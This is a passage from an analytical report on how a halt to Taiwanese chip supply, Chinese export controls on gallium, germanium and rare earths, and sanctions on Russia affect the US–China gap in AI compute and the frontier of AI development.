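*Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper, uses tables of this kind that cover many countries. Such tables also include the chips that the United States imports inside other goods, which AEI estimates at about $50 billion net.

The last step is to remove Taiwan's chips and add up the lost production. If chip-using industries make up 10% of one economy and 4% of another, and a halt cuts their output by half, the first economy loses 5% and the second 2%. The first is 2.5 times as exposed, even if both buy their chips from the same factory. China's exposure is probably high because manufacturing makes up a much larger part of its economy.

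Bloomberg Economics also used input-output tables to estimate what a crisis over Taiwan would cost. Its two most severe scenarios each last a year.

| Scenario | China's GDP | US GDP | World GDP | China's loss as a multiple of the US loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% | 2.8 |
| War between the US and China | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% | 1.7 |

In its model, Bloomberg Economics assumes that output in chip-using industries falls as much as their chip supply, because a single missing part can stop a production line. In the blockade scenario, makers of advanced electronics lose 60% of their output, and industries that use older chips, such as carmaking, lose 30%. Bloomberg Economics then adds 50% tariffs between the United States and China, smaller tariffs between China and US allies, and a shock to financial markets.

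The blockade multiple of 2.8 is close to Epoch AI's 2.7. The match only modestly supports either figure, because the tariffs account for some of China's loss and the two studies use similar methods.

In the war scenario, the gap between the two economies is smaller because China, which has about a third of the world's capacity for older types of chips, stops exporting its own. Makers of advanced electronics outside China lose 75% of their output and other chip-using industries lose 65%, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30% chip shortfall. The American loss could be larger than 6.6%, because the model leaves out Chinese mineral embargoes and probably understates how far AI stocks would fall.

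A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that a cut in Taiwan's chip supply would reduce output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. China's percentage loss would be only about 1.5 times the American one. China loses more in every estimate, but how much more depends heavily on assumptions about trade.

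A country's GDP is a poor guide to its AI compute. When a phone factory in Shenzhen runs out of processors, China's GDP falls, but DeepSeek has as many AI chips as before. A shock can also hurt China's economy while helping its AI developers catch up. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics said in November that slower construction of American data centres could hurt China's economy more than it helps China strategically, because exports of hardware for those data centres have supported China's growth this year.

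### One year without Taiwanese chips

A rough, illustrative calculation shows how differently a halt would affect the two sides' AI compute. It assumes that Taiwan makes no chips in 2026. At the start of that year, the world had about 20 million H100e, of which the United States had 72%, or 14.4 million, and China had 10%, or 2 million. In a normal year, the United States adds 72% of Nvidia's output, or 16.6 million H100e, and China adds the 880,000 that Huawei makes. The last column assumes tenfold annual growth in effective compute after 2026.

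| Situation | US compute, million H100e | China's compute, million H100e | Compute ratio | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 14.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 10.3 months |
| After a year of normal supply | 31.0 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 12.4 months |
| After a year without Taiwan, with Huawei's output intact | 14.4 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.4 months |
| After a year without Taiwan, with Huawei limited to Chinese HBM | 14.4 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 months |

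The halt leaves the United States with a lead four months shorter than it would have after a normal year. It also delays the frontier by four months, since American developers end the year with less than half the compute they would have had. China remains well behind. If China catches up as fast as MIRI estimates, the halt shortens the lead by less than two months.

The ratio depends heavily on Huawei's memory supply. The last row assumes that Huawei makes only 230,000 H100e, about 1% of Nvidia's normal output. If it could also keep making its chips without HBM, it would produce about 500,000 H100e, and the ratio would be 5.8.

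If the halt continued past the first year, the American lead in months would be longer than the table shows because growth would be slower. Even at a ratio of 5.0, China would need about 14 months to reach the American level if algorithms improved threefold and Huawei added another 880,000 H100e each year.

To keep the ratio at 7.2, the United States would need about 6.3 million new H100e from outside Taiwan, or 38% of its normal supply. Arizona, Samsung and Intel would have to provide both the dies and the packaging. AI companies could outbid other customers for the remaining capacity, and prices would rise steeply. ITIF cites an estimate that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. But a factory set up for PC processors couldn't start making Nvidia's designs until engineers had adapted them to its manufacturing process, which can take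 a year or more.

The example's most important omission is the foreign chips that reach China. If those chips had kept China's share of new compute at 10%, the ratio after a normal year would have stayed at 7.2 instead of rising to 10.8. The halt would then have reduced the US lead by about two months instead of four.

The example also leaves out Google's TPUs, which are AI chips that Broadcom helps supply and TSMC makes. Broadcom's shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. A year at that pace, with 72% going to the United States, would raise the normal ratio to about 13 without changing the ratio after a halt. Including Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, which are also left out, would lower the ratio after a halt from 5.0 to 4.6.

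American data centres need printed circuit boards as well as finished chips. The boards hold and connect the chips in a server, and China makes roughly half of the world's supply. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that losing China's supply would probably shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries. In a conflict that also ended trade with China, the United States might have chips made in Arizona that it could not build into servers.

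### Quarantine, blockade, war and settlement

China could disrupt Taiwan's exports without destroying anything, and could gain access to the factories without a fight. The table applies the same example to four cases. After a year with no disruption, the ratio would be 10.8.

| Case | Assumption for the year | Compute ratio afterwards | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The US receives half its normal supply | 7.9 | 1.6 months |
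| Blockade | The US receives nothing; Huawei's output is intact | 5.0 | 4 months |
| War | The US receives nothing; Huawei's output falls by 30% | 5.5 | 4 months |
| Settlement | China receives a quarter of Nvidia's normal output, or the equivalent | 3.1 | About 3 weeks |

In a quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect ships and planes traveling to or from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics describes a version in which the coast guard enforces Chinese customs rules and stops only selected vessels. The inspectors could then delay AI servers while letting chips for Chinese phone factories through.

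China would gain relative to an undisturbed year, at a low economic cost, but the American advantage in the example would grow slightly, from a ratio of 7.2 to 7.9. The inspectors would have to stop more than about 60% of American supply before the ratio fell below its starting level. Doomberg, in *Flipping the Script*, discusses a scenario by the writer Freymann in which China tightens its hold in small steps. None of the steps automatically breaks a supply chain, so the United States has to decide whether to escalate.

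A blockade stops all trade but leaves the factories intact. Short of a settlement, it gives China the largest gain in compute relative to the United States, while China's economy loses more. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, but thinks a real blockade would end much sooner than the year it models. If the United States lost only three months of supply, the ratio would still rise to 9.3. After the blockade, factories that had stood idle for lack of materials might need months to restart exports.

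Estimates of a blockade's cost vary almost as much as those of Taiwan's market share. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity, that China would lose 7% of its output in the first year and the world 2.8%. Both figures are lower than Bloomberg Economics', but the institute's estimate for Taiwan, nearly 40%, is about three times Bloomberg's 12.5%.

A blockade might also ease Huawei's memory shortage. South Korean companies make most of their HBM for chips that TSMC produces, and without those chips they would have large stocks and few buyers. Selling to Huawei would still be illegal, but smugglers would find memory easier to get.

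A war that destroyed the plants would hurt both sides. China would still gain compute relative to the United States, but if its own factories ran short of foreign materials, it would gain less than in a blockade. The table uses Bloomberg Economics' figure of a 30% chip shortfall for Chinese manufacturing. Huawei's loss could be larger, because foreign memory would be hard to get. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost South Korea 23% of its GDP, largely by disrupting shipping and the electronics trade.

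A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants would affect the ranking for years, but it would probably narrow the American lead without reversing it. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, enough to lift China past the 14.4 million that the United States has in the example. But this would put China ahead only if the United States replaced none of its lost supply for four years and the war left China's expansion undisturbed, a very unlikely combination.

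A settlement that gave China access to Taiwan's output would shift more compute than a halt, and would hardly slow frontier AI development. If China received a quarter of Nvidia's normal output, or an equal amount of Chinese-designed compute, the American lead would fall to about six months. If Beijing also kept the rest from American buyers, the ratio would fall to 1.7, a lead of less than three months.

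Access to TSMC alone would not produce that result. Huawei's dies would still need HBM, which the company already lacks, and TSMC would still need American, Dutch and Japanese tools. Bloomberg Economics suggests Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the chip industry there. If the controls covered tools and spare parts, the factories would gradually become less useful to China, but American companies would also lose supply.

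*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise for the research institute RAND. US officials, congressional staff and people from industries that use chips played out American responses to a peaceful and a contested Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. The American side never gained an advantage in either scenario. The players found no good short-term options, and most had not known how long an alternative supply would take to build or how much it would cost.

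Such an exercise shows what informed people overlook under pressure, but its outcome depends on the players and the scenario. This exercise also took place before the Arizona plant opened. Its result for a peaceful takeover fits the compute example, in which the United States loses the most when the factories keep running but supply someone else.

### Whether dependence deters China

Taiwan's factories may protect the island by making an attack too expensive. An earlier edition of Bloomberg Economics' study, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, argued that the cost gives all sides a strong incentive to avoid a crisis. Bloomberg now estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year. Martin and colleagues argue that the advantage belongs to whichever side can better withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips, so dependence deters China only if China would suffer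 more than its opponents.

China would suffer the larger loss of economic output. But the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. China's plans to make its AI chips without TSMC also reduce what its AI developers would lose in a halt. The prospect of losing Taiwanese chips is therefore becoming a weaker deterrent where AI is concerned, though not necessarily for the rest of the Chinese economy.

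A growing American lead could have the opposite effect, because Beijing would fall further behind by waiting. In the example, a year of normal supply raises the compute ratio from 7.2 to 10.8, while a halt lowers it to 5.0. If Chinese leaders expected AI to decide the military balance, they might prefer the halt. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* argues that AI agents will probably soon give armies an advantage in making decisions, so the AI race affects the risk of a crisis, and a crisis could redirect the race. Chinese leaders would have more reason to prefer a halt if AI began to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then matter more.

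For now, the case for deterrence is stronger. In the example, a year-long halt reduces China's lag by at most about four months, leaving it eight months behind. China also loses 9 to 11% of its GDP and risks a failed invasion. Smuggled, rented and licensed chips together also shorten the American lead by about four months, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Chinese leaders also lack clear evidence that waiting would put them further behind. The measured lag hasn't grown in step with the compute ratio, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought in September that China had narrowed the gap since May.

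China would weigh a quarantine differently. Bloomberg Economics expects that a moderate rise in tensions, the most likely of its five scenarios, would cost China only 0.6% of its GDP. If selective inspections cost about as much, the economic damage would do little to deter China, and slowing American AI could be a real reason to try them. The risk of escalation would still discourage a quarantine, especially if China stopped enough shipments to narrow the compute ratio.

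More chip production in Arizona would reduce what China could gain from any of these moves except a settlement. It could also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. Trump has already questioned the logic of defending the island, and one of the strongest arguments against him would disappear if the American AI industry no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

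## China's controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium

China can respond to American limits on AI chip exports by withholding minerals that the makers of those chips need. Since 2023, it has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and many of the 17 rare earth metals, mostly because of American chip controls and tariffs. The restrictions have so far had little or no effect on how much compute American AI developers have, but they have probably made Washington more cautious about tightening its own controls.

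### What data centres and chip plants need

AI processors consist mostly of silicon. The minerals below go mainly into the equipment around the processors and the machines that make them.

| Mineral | Use in a data centre | Use in a chip plant |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters; lasers for optical links between servers | Little, if the plant makes AI processors |
| Germanium | Optical fibre; some fast communication chips | Thin silicon-germanium layers in some transistors |
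| Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Magnets in fans, pumps and hard drives | Magnets in the motors of chipmaking tools |
| Cerium | Little | Polishing agents |
| Yttrium | Heat-resistant coatings in gas turbines, which power some sites | Protective coatings inside etching machines |

A data centre needs these minerals mainly when it is built, and there are often substitutes. Gallium nitride power converters switch faster and withstand higher voltages than silicon ones, but a builder who couldn't get them could use silicon converters, which are bulkier and waste more electricity.

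Chip plants need a continuing supply of yttrium. Their etching machines carve circuits with plasma, which also wears away the machines' own parts. Particles from those parts can fall on a wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium compounds, as 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Worn parts need replacing, and a plant must test any other coating before switching to it.

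Nearly all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, so a Chinese ban on sales to the United States alone would hardly affect their production, but a licence system that covers every country could. TSMC has asked its suppliers for tools without Chinese rare-earth magnets, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

### The controls and the truces

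China has imposed four main sets of controls on these minerals. The table matches each set with the American action that preceded it, following USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

| Date | Chinese measure | American action before it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for all exports of gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 | In force |
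| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Chip controls of December 2024 | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, and for related magnets | Tariffs of April 2025 | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for processing technology and for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

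The December 2024 ban was the first Chinese measure to prohibit companies in other countries from passing on controlled Chinese materials. Beijing warned South Korean makers of batteries, transformers and electronics that they could face sanctions if they did so.

The October 2025 rules went much further. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the product's value, or if it was made using Chinese processing technology. For a $200 million lithography machine, the threshold would have been $200,000 of rare earths. Beijing also said it would review exports for advanced chips case by case, which would have let it choose which chipmakers to supply.

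Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in late 2025, and China suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for a year. In November 2026, it extended both suspensions by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as part of negotiations over a lasting trade deal. A ban on supplying American military users remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

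The truce therefore left the two older licence systems untouched. An American buyer of gallium or yttrium still needs a Chinese exporter with a licence, and Beijing can slow or refuse licences without announcing a new rule.

### Gallium: higher prices but no lost supply

Gallium became more expensive within weeks of the first controls. According to the US trade agency USITC, the price in yuan rose 18% from July to October 2023, to the equivalent of $270 a kilogram, while global prices rose 68%. The American defence stockpile could not help because it reportedly held germanium but no gallium, the United Nations University (UNU) noted after the December 2024 ban.

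The ban didn't stop gallium from reaching the United States. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) estimates that American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, although the ban was in force until November, and that their average price rose only about 30%, to $580 a kilogram. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity primary gallium, so much of the imported metal was probably Chinese gallium that other countries had stored, refined or resold, though some may have come from recycled scrap. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by 24%, so rerouting worked less well for finished materials.

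Gallium prices outside China rose much faster after China suspended the ban. They reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times their level at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026) reports that high-purity gallium cost about $2,350 a kilogram in Europe by late May. In November, gallium cost 12 times as much abroad as in China.

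CSIS takes the price rise as a sign that the truce brought little new supply. But Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026) shows that China's gallium exports in December 2025 were 130% higher than a year earlier, so the suspension did release some metal. Prices may have kept rising for two other reasons. The growth of AI data centres is increasing demand, according to Argus' *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals*. Exporters must also still name the final user of every shipment, which Fastmarkets, a price-reporting agency, says stops foreign traders from building up stocks before they have buyers. Higher demand alone wouldn't explain the gap between Chinese and foreign prices, because without the licences traders would buy in China and sell abroad until the gap closed.

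AI companies can afford these prices. China's net exports of gallium in 2022 were 159 tonnes, which would cost about $320 million at $2,000 a kilogram, or about six hours of Nvidia's current revenue. If China partly cut supply, AI hardware makers could outbid the makers of LED lamps and other cheap goods, who would feel the shortage first. Military suppliers are in a worse position. Argus found some sellers reluctant to supply them at all, for fear of losing their own Chinese supply.

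New gallium production could start fairly soon, because factories can extract the metal as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. The Greek company Metlen plans to start in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). That is almost a third of what China exported in 2022.

### Yttrium: a shortage that hasn't reached chipmakers

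Yttrium is harder to replace. Rare earths occur together in ore, and separating them takes a long series of chemical steps. 王 cites an estimate that China has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating the heavy rare earths, a group that usually includes yttrium. In November 2026, a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe, about 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144.

The shortage has moved slowly along the supply chain. Ten months after the licences began in April 2025, two North American coating companies had paused some production, and one was saving its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers. In August 2026, the Japanese materials company Mitsui Kinzoku said it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China. In November, the Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia still reported no effect on its production.

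Stocks at each stage probably explain the delay, so Kioxia's experience doesn't prove that chip plants are safe. The Japanese government keeps its rare-metal reserves secret and has denied a Financial Times report that supplies could run critically low within months.

Japan's experience also shows that Beijing can use the same licences differently over time. China exported 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025, although the licences applied for most of that period, but only 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70%. Relations between China and Japan had worsened, and in February 2026 China put Japanese companies and organisations on export control and watch lists, according to Global Times. American supply also fell from about 60 tonnes in March 2026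 to none in May and June, then partly resumed in July.

Rerouting has become harder too. Some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship yttrium even with a licence, because they fear the buyer will resell it to a restricted user. By contrast, American import figures suggest that resale of gallium through other countries was widespread in 2025.

The yttrium shortage can also hurt China's own chip industry. Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to turn Chinese yttrium into coating materials in Japan and sell them to Chinese toolmakers. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, has reportedly told mainland customers that it will cut their supply of ABF, an insulating film used in chip packages, by 30%. James (2026) reports in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* that Ajinomoto holds more than 95% of the market and China makes less than 5% of the ABF it needs. If the cut lasts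 and Chinese substitutes fail, it could reduce Huawei's output before the yttrium shortage reduces TSMC's.

### Estimates of the damage

The most detailed estimate comes from the US Geological Survey. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) models a year in which China exports no gallium or germanium to any country.

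They first estimated how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. If the gallium price rises by 10%, buyers use about 5% less and producers make about 4% more. From these responses, and from stocks and spare capacity outside China, they calculated the new price and the amount of metal still available. They then used input-output tables to find the economy that stays as close as possible to the old one with less metal. The model minimises

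Σ(z′ − z)² + Σ(y′ − y)² + Σ(v′ − v)²

where z is what industries buy from one another, y is what final customers buy and v is the value each industry adds. The marks show values after the cut.

| Result of a complete one-year cut | Gallium | Germanium | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price outside China | More than 2.5 times as high | 26% higher | |
| Metal available outside China | 39.5% less | 5.5% less | |
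| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Range for the GDP loss | $1.7–8.2 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

Restricting germanium exports causes less damage than restricting gallium exports because other countries have larger stocks of germanium and more spare capacity to produce it. Stocks alone could replace 58% of China's net germanium exports. American makers of chips and related devices bear nearly half of the loss from gallium restrictions.

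Even the gallium loss is only about 0.013% of American GDP, roughly 1/250 of the share that Bloomberg Economics expects America to lose in a year-long blockade of Taiwan. The model uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom, so it may understate the damage to data-centre equipment. Prices have already risen more than it predicted, even though supply has not been cut off completely. But higher prices account for only 6% of the modelled gallium loss, and the rest comes from the shortage of metal. Since American gallium imports grew in 2025, the actual loss that year was probably much smaller than the modelled $3.1 billion.

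Of all the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, more than 5% comes from China, according to an October 2026 finding reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The figure apparently comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose report found that American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on these inputs. China's share would therefore be worth at least $1.35 billion. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* reports that chipmakers buy 95% of these inputs from American, European and Japanese firms, but only 68% is made in those places (Liang and Wang, 2026).

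The share of American chip production at risk could differ from 5%, because a plant might replace a Chinese pump within weeks but stop entirely for lack of a cheap gas. *No Gas, No Chips* (AEI, 2026) estimates that specialty gases and chemicals worth about $5 billion a year support a chip industry worth $1 trillion. Chinese mineral controls are already helping to raise the prices of chipmaking materials, along with AI demand and the conflict in the Middle East, according to *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026). The 5% figure is also for plants in the United States, while most American AI compute comes from Taiwan.

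None of these estimates measures lost AI compute. Based on the figures from the Taiwan example, a mineral shortage that cut a year's new American compute by 10% would delay the frontier by about nine days. No public evidence shows that the shortages have caused even that much delay.

### Did minerals win looser chip controls?

China won no visible concessions with its first mineral controls. The United States expanded its chip controls in October 2023, two months after the gallium and germanium licensing requirements took effect, and again in December 2024.

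The rare-earth licences of 2025 were more effective, largely because they threatened industries other than AI. The USCC found that the lack of magnets endangered production of cars, weapons and medical devices. In May 2026, Reuters reported that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get Chinese rare earths, and that the White House had raised the shortage with Beijing.

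The clearest American concession concerned the Entity List. In September 2025, the United States extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have stopped Chinese firms from buying American technology through many of their subsidiaries. China responded with its October rules, and in November both governments suspended these measures for a year. Beijing had traded one new restriction for another, while the main controls on chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place.

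The case is weaker for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, which Washington agreed to let China buy in July and December 2025. Both decisions came after rare-earth negotiations, but Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for its own reasons. China then restricted H20 imports, which suggests that the chip was not Beijing's most important demand.

Minerals remained near the top of the agenda in 2026. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a policy briefing, says China's cuts arguably produced a détente in trade and technology that led to Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A White House fact sheet listed a Chinese promise to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among the visit's results. *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (Home, 2026) says yttrium was still expected to be high on the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington in September. When American officials raised rare earths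 again in a call on November 6, the Chinese side brought up recent American restrictions in response, 王 reports.

Later events suggest that China does not have a veto over chip policy. The United States restricted chip rentals on November 19 and put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. The next day, China still extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. It may have wanted to protect the trade talks or save the ban for a larger dispute.

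China's minerals probably affect the AI lead more by deterring Washington from tightening its chip controls than by getting it to lift them. The licensed H200 sales have barely shortened the American lead, but Rhodium Group's projections imply that strict enforcement would make the lead about three months longer in 2027 than supervised rentals would. If fear of Chinese retaliation kept Washington from strict enforcement, China's minerals would account for that three-month difference.

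A mineral cut would shorten the American lead by three months through lost production only if it stopped about four fifths of a year's new American compute and left China's untouched. It would also end China's trade truce and invite retaliation against Chinese chip plants, so the threat is probably more useful to Beijing than the cut itself.

### How long the leverage could last

High prices and government support are bringing new suppliers into the market. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. Lynas, an Australian company, plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and France's Solvay has signed a contract for Brazilian material that should start shipping the same year. Companies are also buying capacity further along the supply chain. The American company Energy Fuels agreed to pay $1.9 billion for the German magnet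 maker VAC (Evelyn, 2026, *Energy Fuels acquires German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 bln*).

Chip plants need such small amounts that a few new suppliers could protect them long before the West could replace all Chinese rare earths. AEI considers full self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry but argues that mineral reserves and second suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from more than 90% to 60% after the two countries' 2010 dispute, but that took well over a decade, and Japan was still exposed in 2026.

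Larger volumes will take longer. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* predicts that most new projects will not reach scale until around 2035. According to the USCC, a new mine takes 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to production. China also restricts exports of the technology for separating rare earths. In 2025, the American company MP Materials could process only about half of what it mined.

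The price gap is also an obstacle, because a refinery that is profitable when yttrium oxide costs $1.15 million a tonne could fail if China relaxed its licences and foreign prices fell towards $9,144. Beijing could therefore discourage competitors by selling more. Metlen has sold a quarter of its planned gallium to an American technology company, but European customers have been reluctant to sign long contracts.

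Governments can remove some of that risk by guaranteeing prices. The US Defense Department has promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two magnet metals, neodymium and praseodymium, for ten years. In August 2025, they sold for $88 a kilogram in China. Similar guarantees for gallium would be cheap because the market is small, and China's control of the supply could weaken noticeably by 2028. For yttrium and the other heavy rare earths, China will probably keep most of its leverage until at least 2028, and perhaps well into the 2030s.

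## Sanctions on Russia and the 2026 war in the Gulf

The supply shocks from sanctions on Russia and the war with Iran did not noticeably slow frontier AI development. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it lost most of its imports of AI chips, and most of its leading developers now build on Chinese models. The war with Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, but chip production kept growing.

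### What Russia lost

Russia was a distant follower in AI even before the invasion. A month into the war, Fortune (2022) reported that the United States and China were widely considered the two dominant powers and that Russia trailed them on key benchmarks. Russia was stronger in some areas. An expert close to the AI team at Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development, told RFE/RL (2025) that the country had had a chance to become a world leader in image generation.

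Hardware was Russia's main weakness. Russia had little advanced chipmaking, and TSMC made some of the leading Russian designs. In 2022, the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including some foreign chips made with American equipment or software. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan soon imposed similar bans. Huawei stockpiled memory before the American ban on HBM, but Russian companies had not bought expensive GPUs before the bans, according to The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race*.

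By 2024, Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data that To Vima republished. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of the remaining imports, up from 22% in 2021, but this was only about 15% of the pre-war total. If the pre-war level is that of 2021, shipments from China and Hong Kong fell by a third, and those from everywhere else fell by 98%.

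The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* notes that the trade data miss some shipments through third countries. Smuggling has become harder, though. A Novaya Gazeta Europe investigation, cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), found that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Russian companies are now looking to China. The bank VTB has been switching to Chinese GPUs since March 2026, according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer*, and in May Sber said it wanted Chinese chips too. But Chinese chipmakers serve domestic customers first, and Russian buyers could wait years.

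Russia also lost people, services and money. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, a technology entrepreneur who now lives in Prague, says 70 to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left, but this is only her personal estimate. The cloud providers Microsoft and Oracle suspended their Russian operations, according to Gateway House. Russian bank cards no longer work abroad, so Russians need a middleman even to buy a ChatGPT subscription.

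If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lasting 84% cut in new chips would eventually add nearly ten months to Russia's lag. The true loss is probably larger, because without sanctions Russian companies would have bought more chips as the AI boom grew. But sanctions don't explain all of Russia's weakness. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts much of the blame on weak property rights and the concentration of political power. He notes that research spending as a share of Russian GDP has barely changed since 2010, so stagnation began long before the chip bans.

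### From Yandex to Nebius

Some of Russia's AI capacity moved to the countries sanctioning it. Yandex, often called Russia's Google, had a Dutch parent company and shares listed on Nasdaq, which suspended trading in the shares days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The company's co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned as chief executive in 2022 after the European Union sanctioned him, and later condemned the invasion.

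In July 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent finished selling its Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion in cash and shares. Reuters' *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal* (2024) called it the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion. The parent kept four businesses in AI cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education technology, according to MediaPost's *Yandex Split Final, Russian Assets Sold In $5.4B Deal*. The parent renamed itself Nebius Group and stayed in Amsterdam.

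Most of Yandex remained Russian, since the business it sold had more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees, according to Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. But Nebius could legally buy Nvidia chips and sell computing power to Western customers. It also had money to invest from the sale, which brought in $2.8 billion, according to Interfax's *Netherlands-based Yandex N.V. exits capital of Russian Yandex* (2024). In 2025, Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

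Nebius left nearly all the existing assets with the Russian business but kept access to new chips, which soon matters more when the world's compute is growing so fast. Kiselev adds that a company based in Russia couldn't have won the Microsoft contract even without sanctions, because no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its data.

### Russian AI in 2025 and 2026

Russia is now far behind the frontier in money, computing power and models.

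| Measure | Russia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $1.5–2.5 billion on AI hardware, all companies | $635–665 billion in capital spending by four American companies |
| Data-centre power | 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, all data centres | 1.3 gigawatts at one American AI campus near Memphis |
| Venture funding in 2024 | About $30 million, all AI companies | More than $6 billion for OpenAI alone |
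| Chip manufacturing | Aims to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030 | American chipmakers are moving to 2-nanometre chips |

The spending comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the American figure also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Even so, the four companies are spending at least 250 times as much. The power comparison understates the gap, because many Russian data centres do ordinary computing rather than AI work.

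In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models. It ranked below older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four were built on Qwen, the open-weight model family from China's Alibaba. The exception was Sber's GigaChat, which failed some basic tasks.

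Yandex acknowledges that it started training its Alice model from the parameters of a Qwen model instead of from random numbers, and says this cut the training time by about a factor of ten. Its customers also use Chinese models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the text on its AI platform, while Qwen processed 21% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

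Russian industry leaders gave a much more favourable estimate in September 2025, putting the country about six months behind its competitors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Given the LM Arena ranking, that is hard to believe for models developed in Russia, but it is more plausible for the AI that Russians can use, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier. Sanctions therefore damaged Russia's ability to develop AI much more than its access to capable models. That access now depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models.

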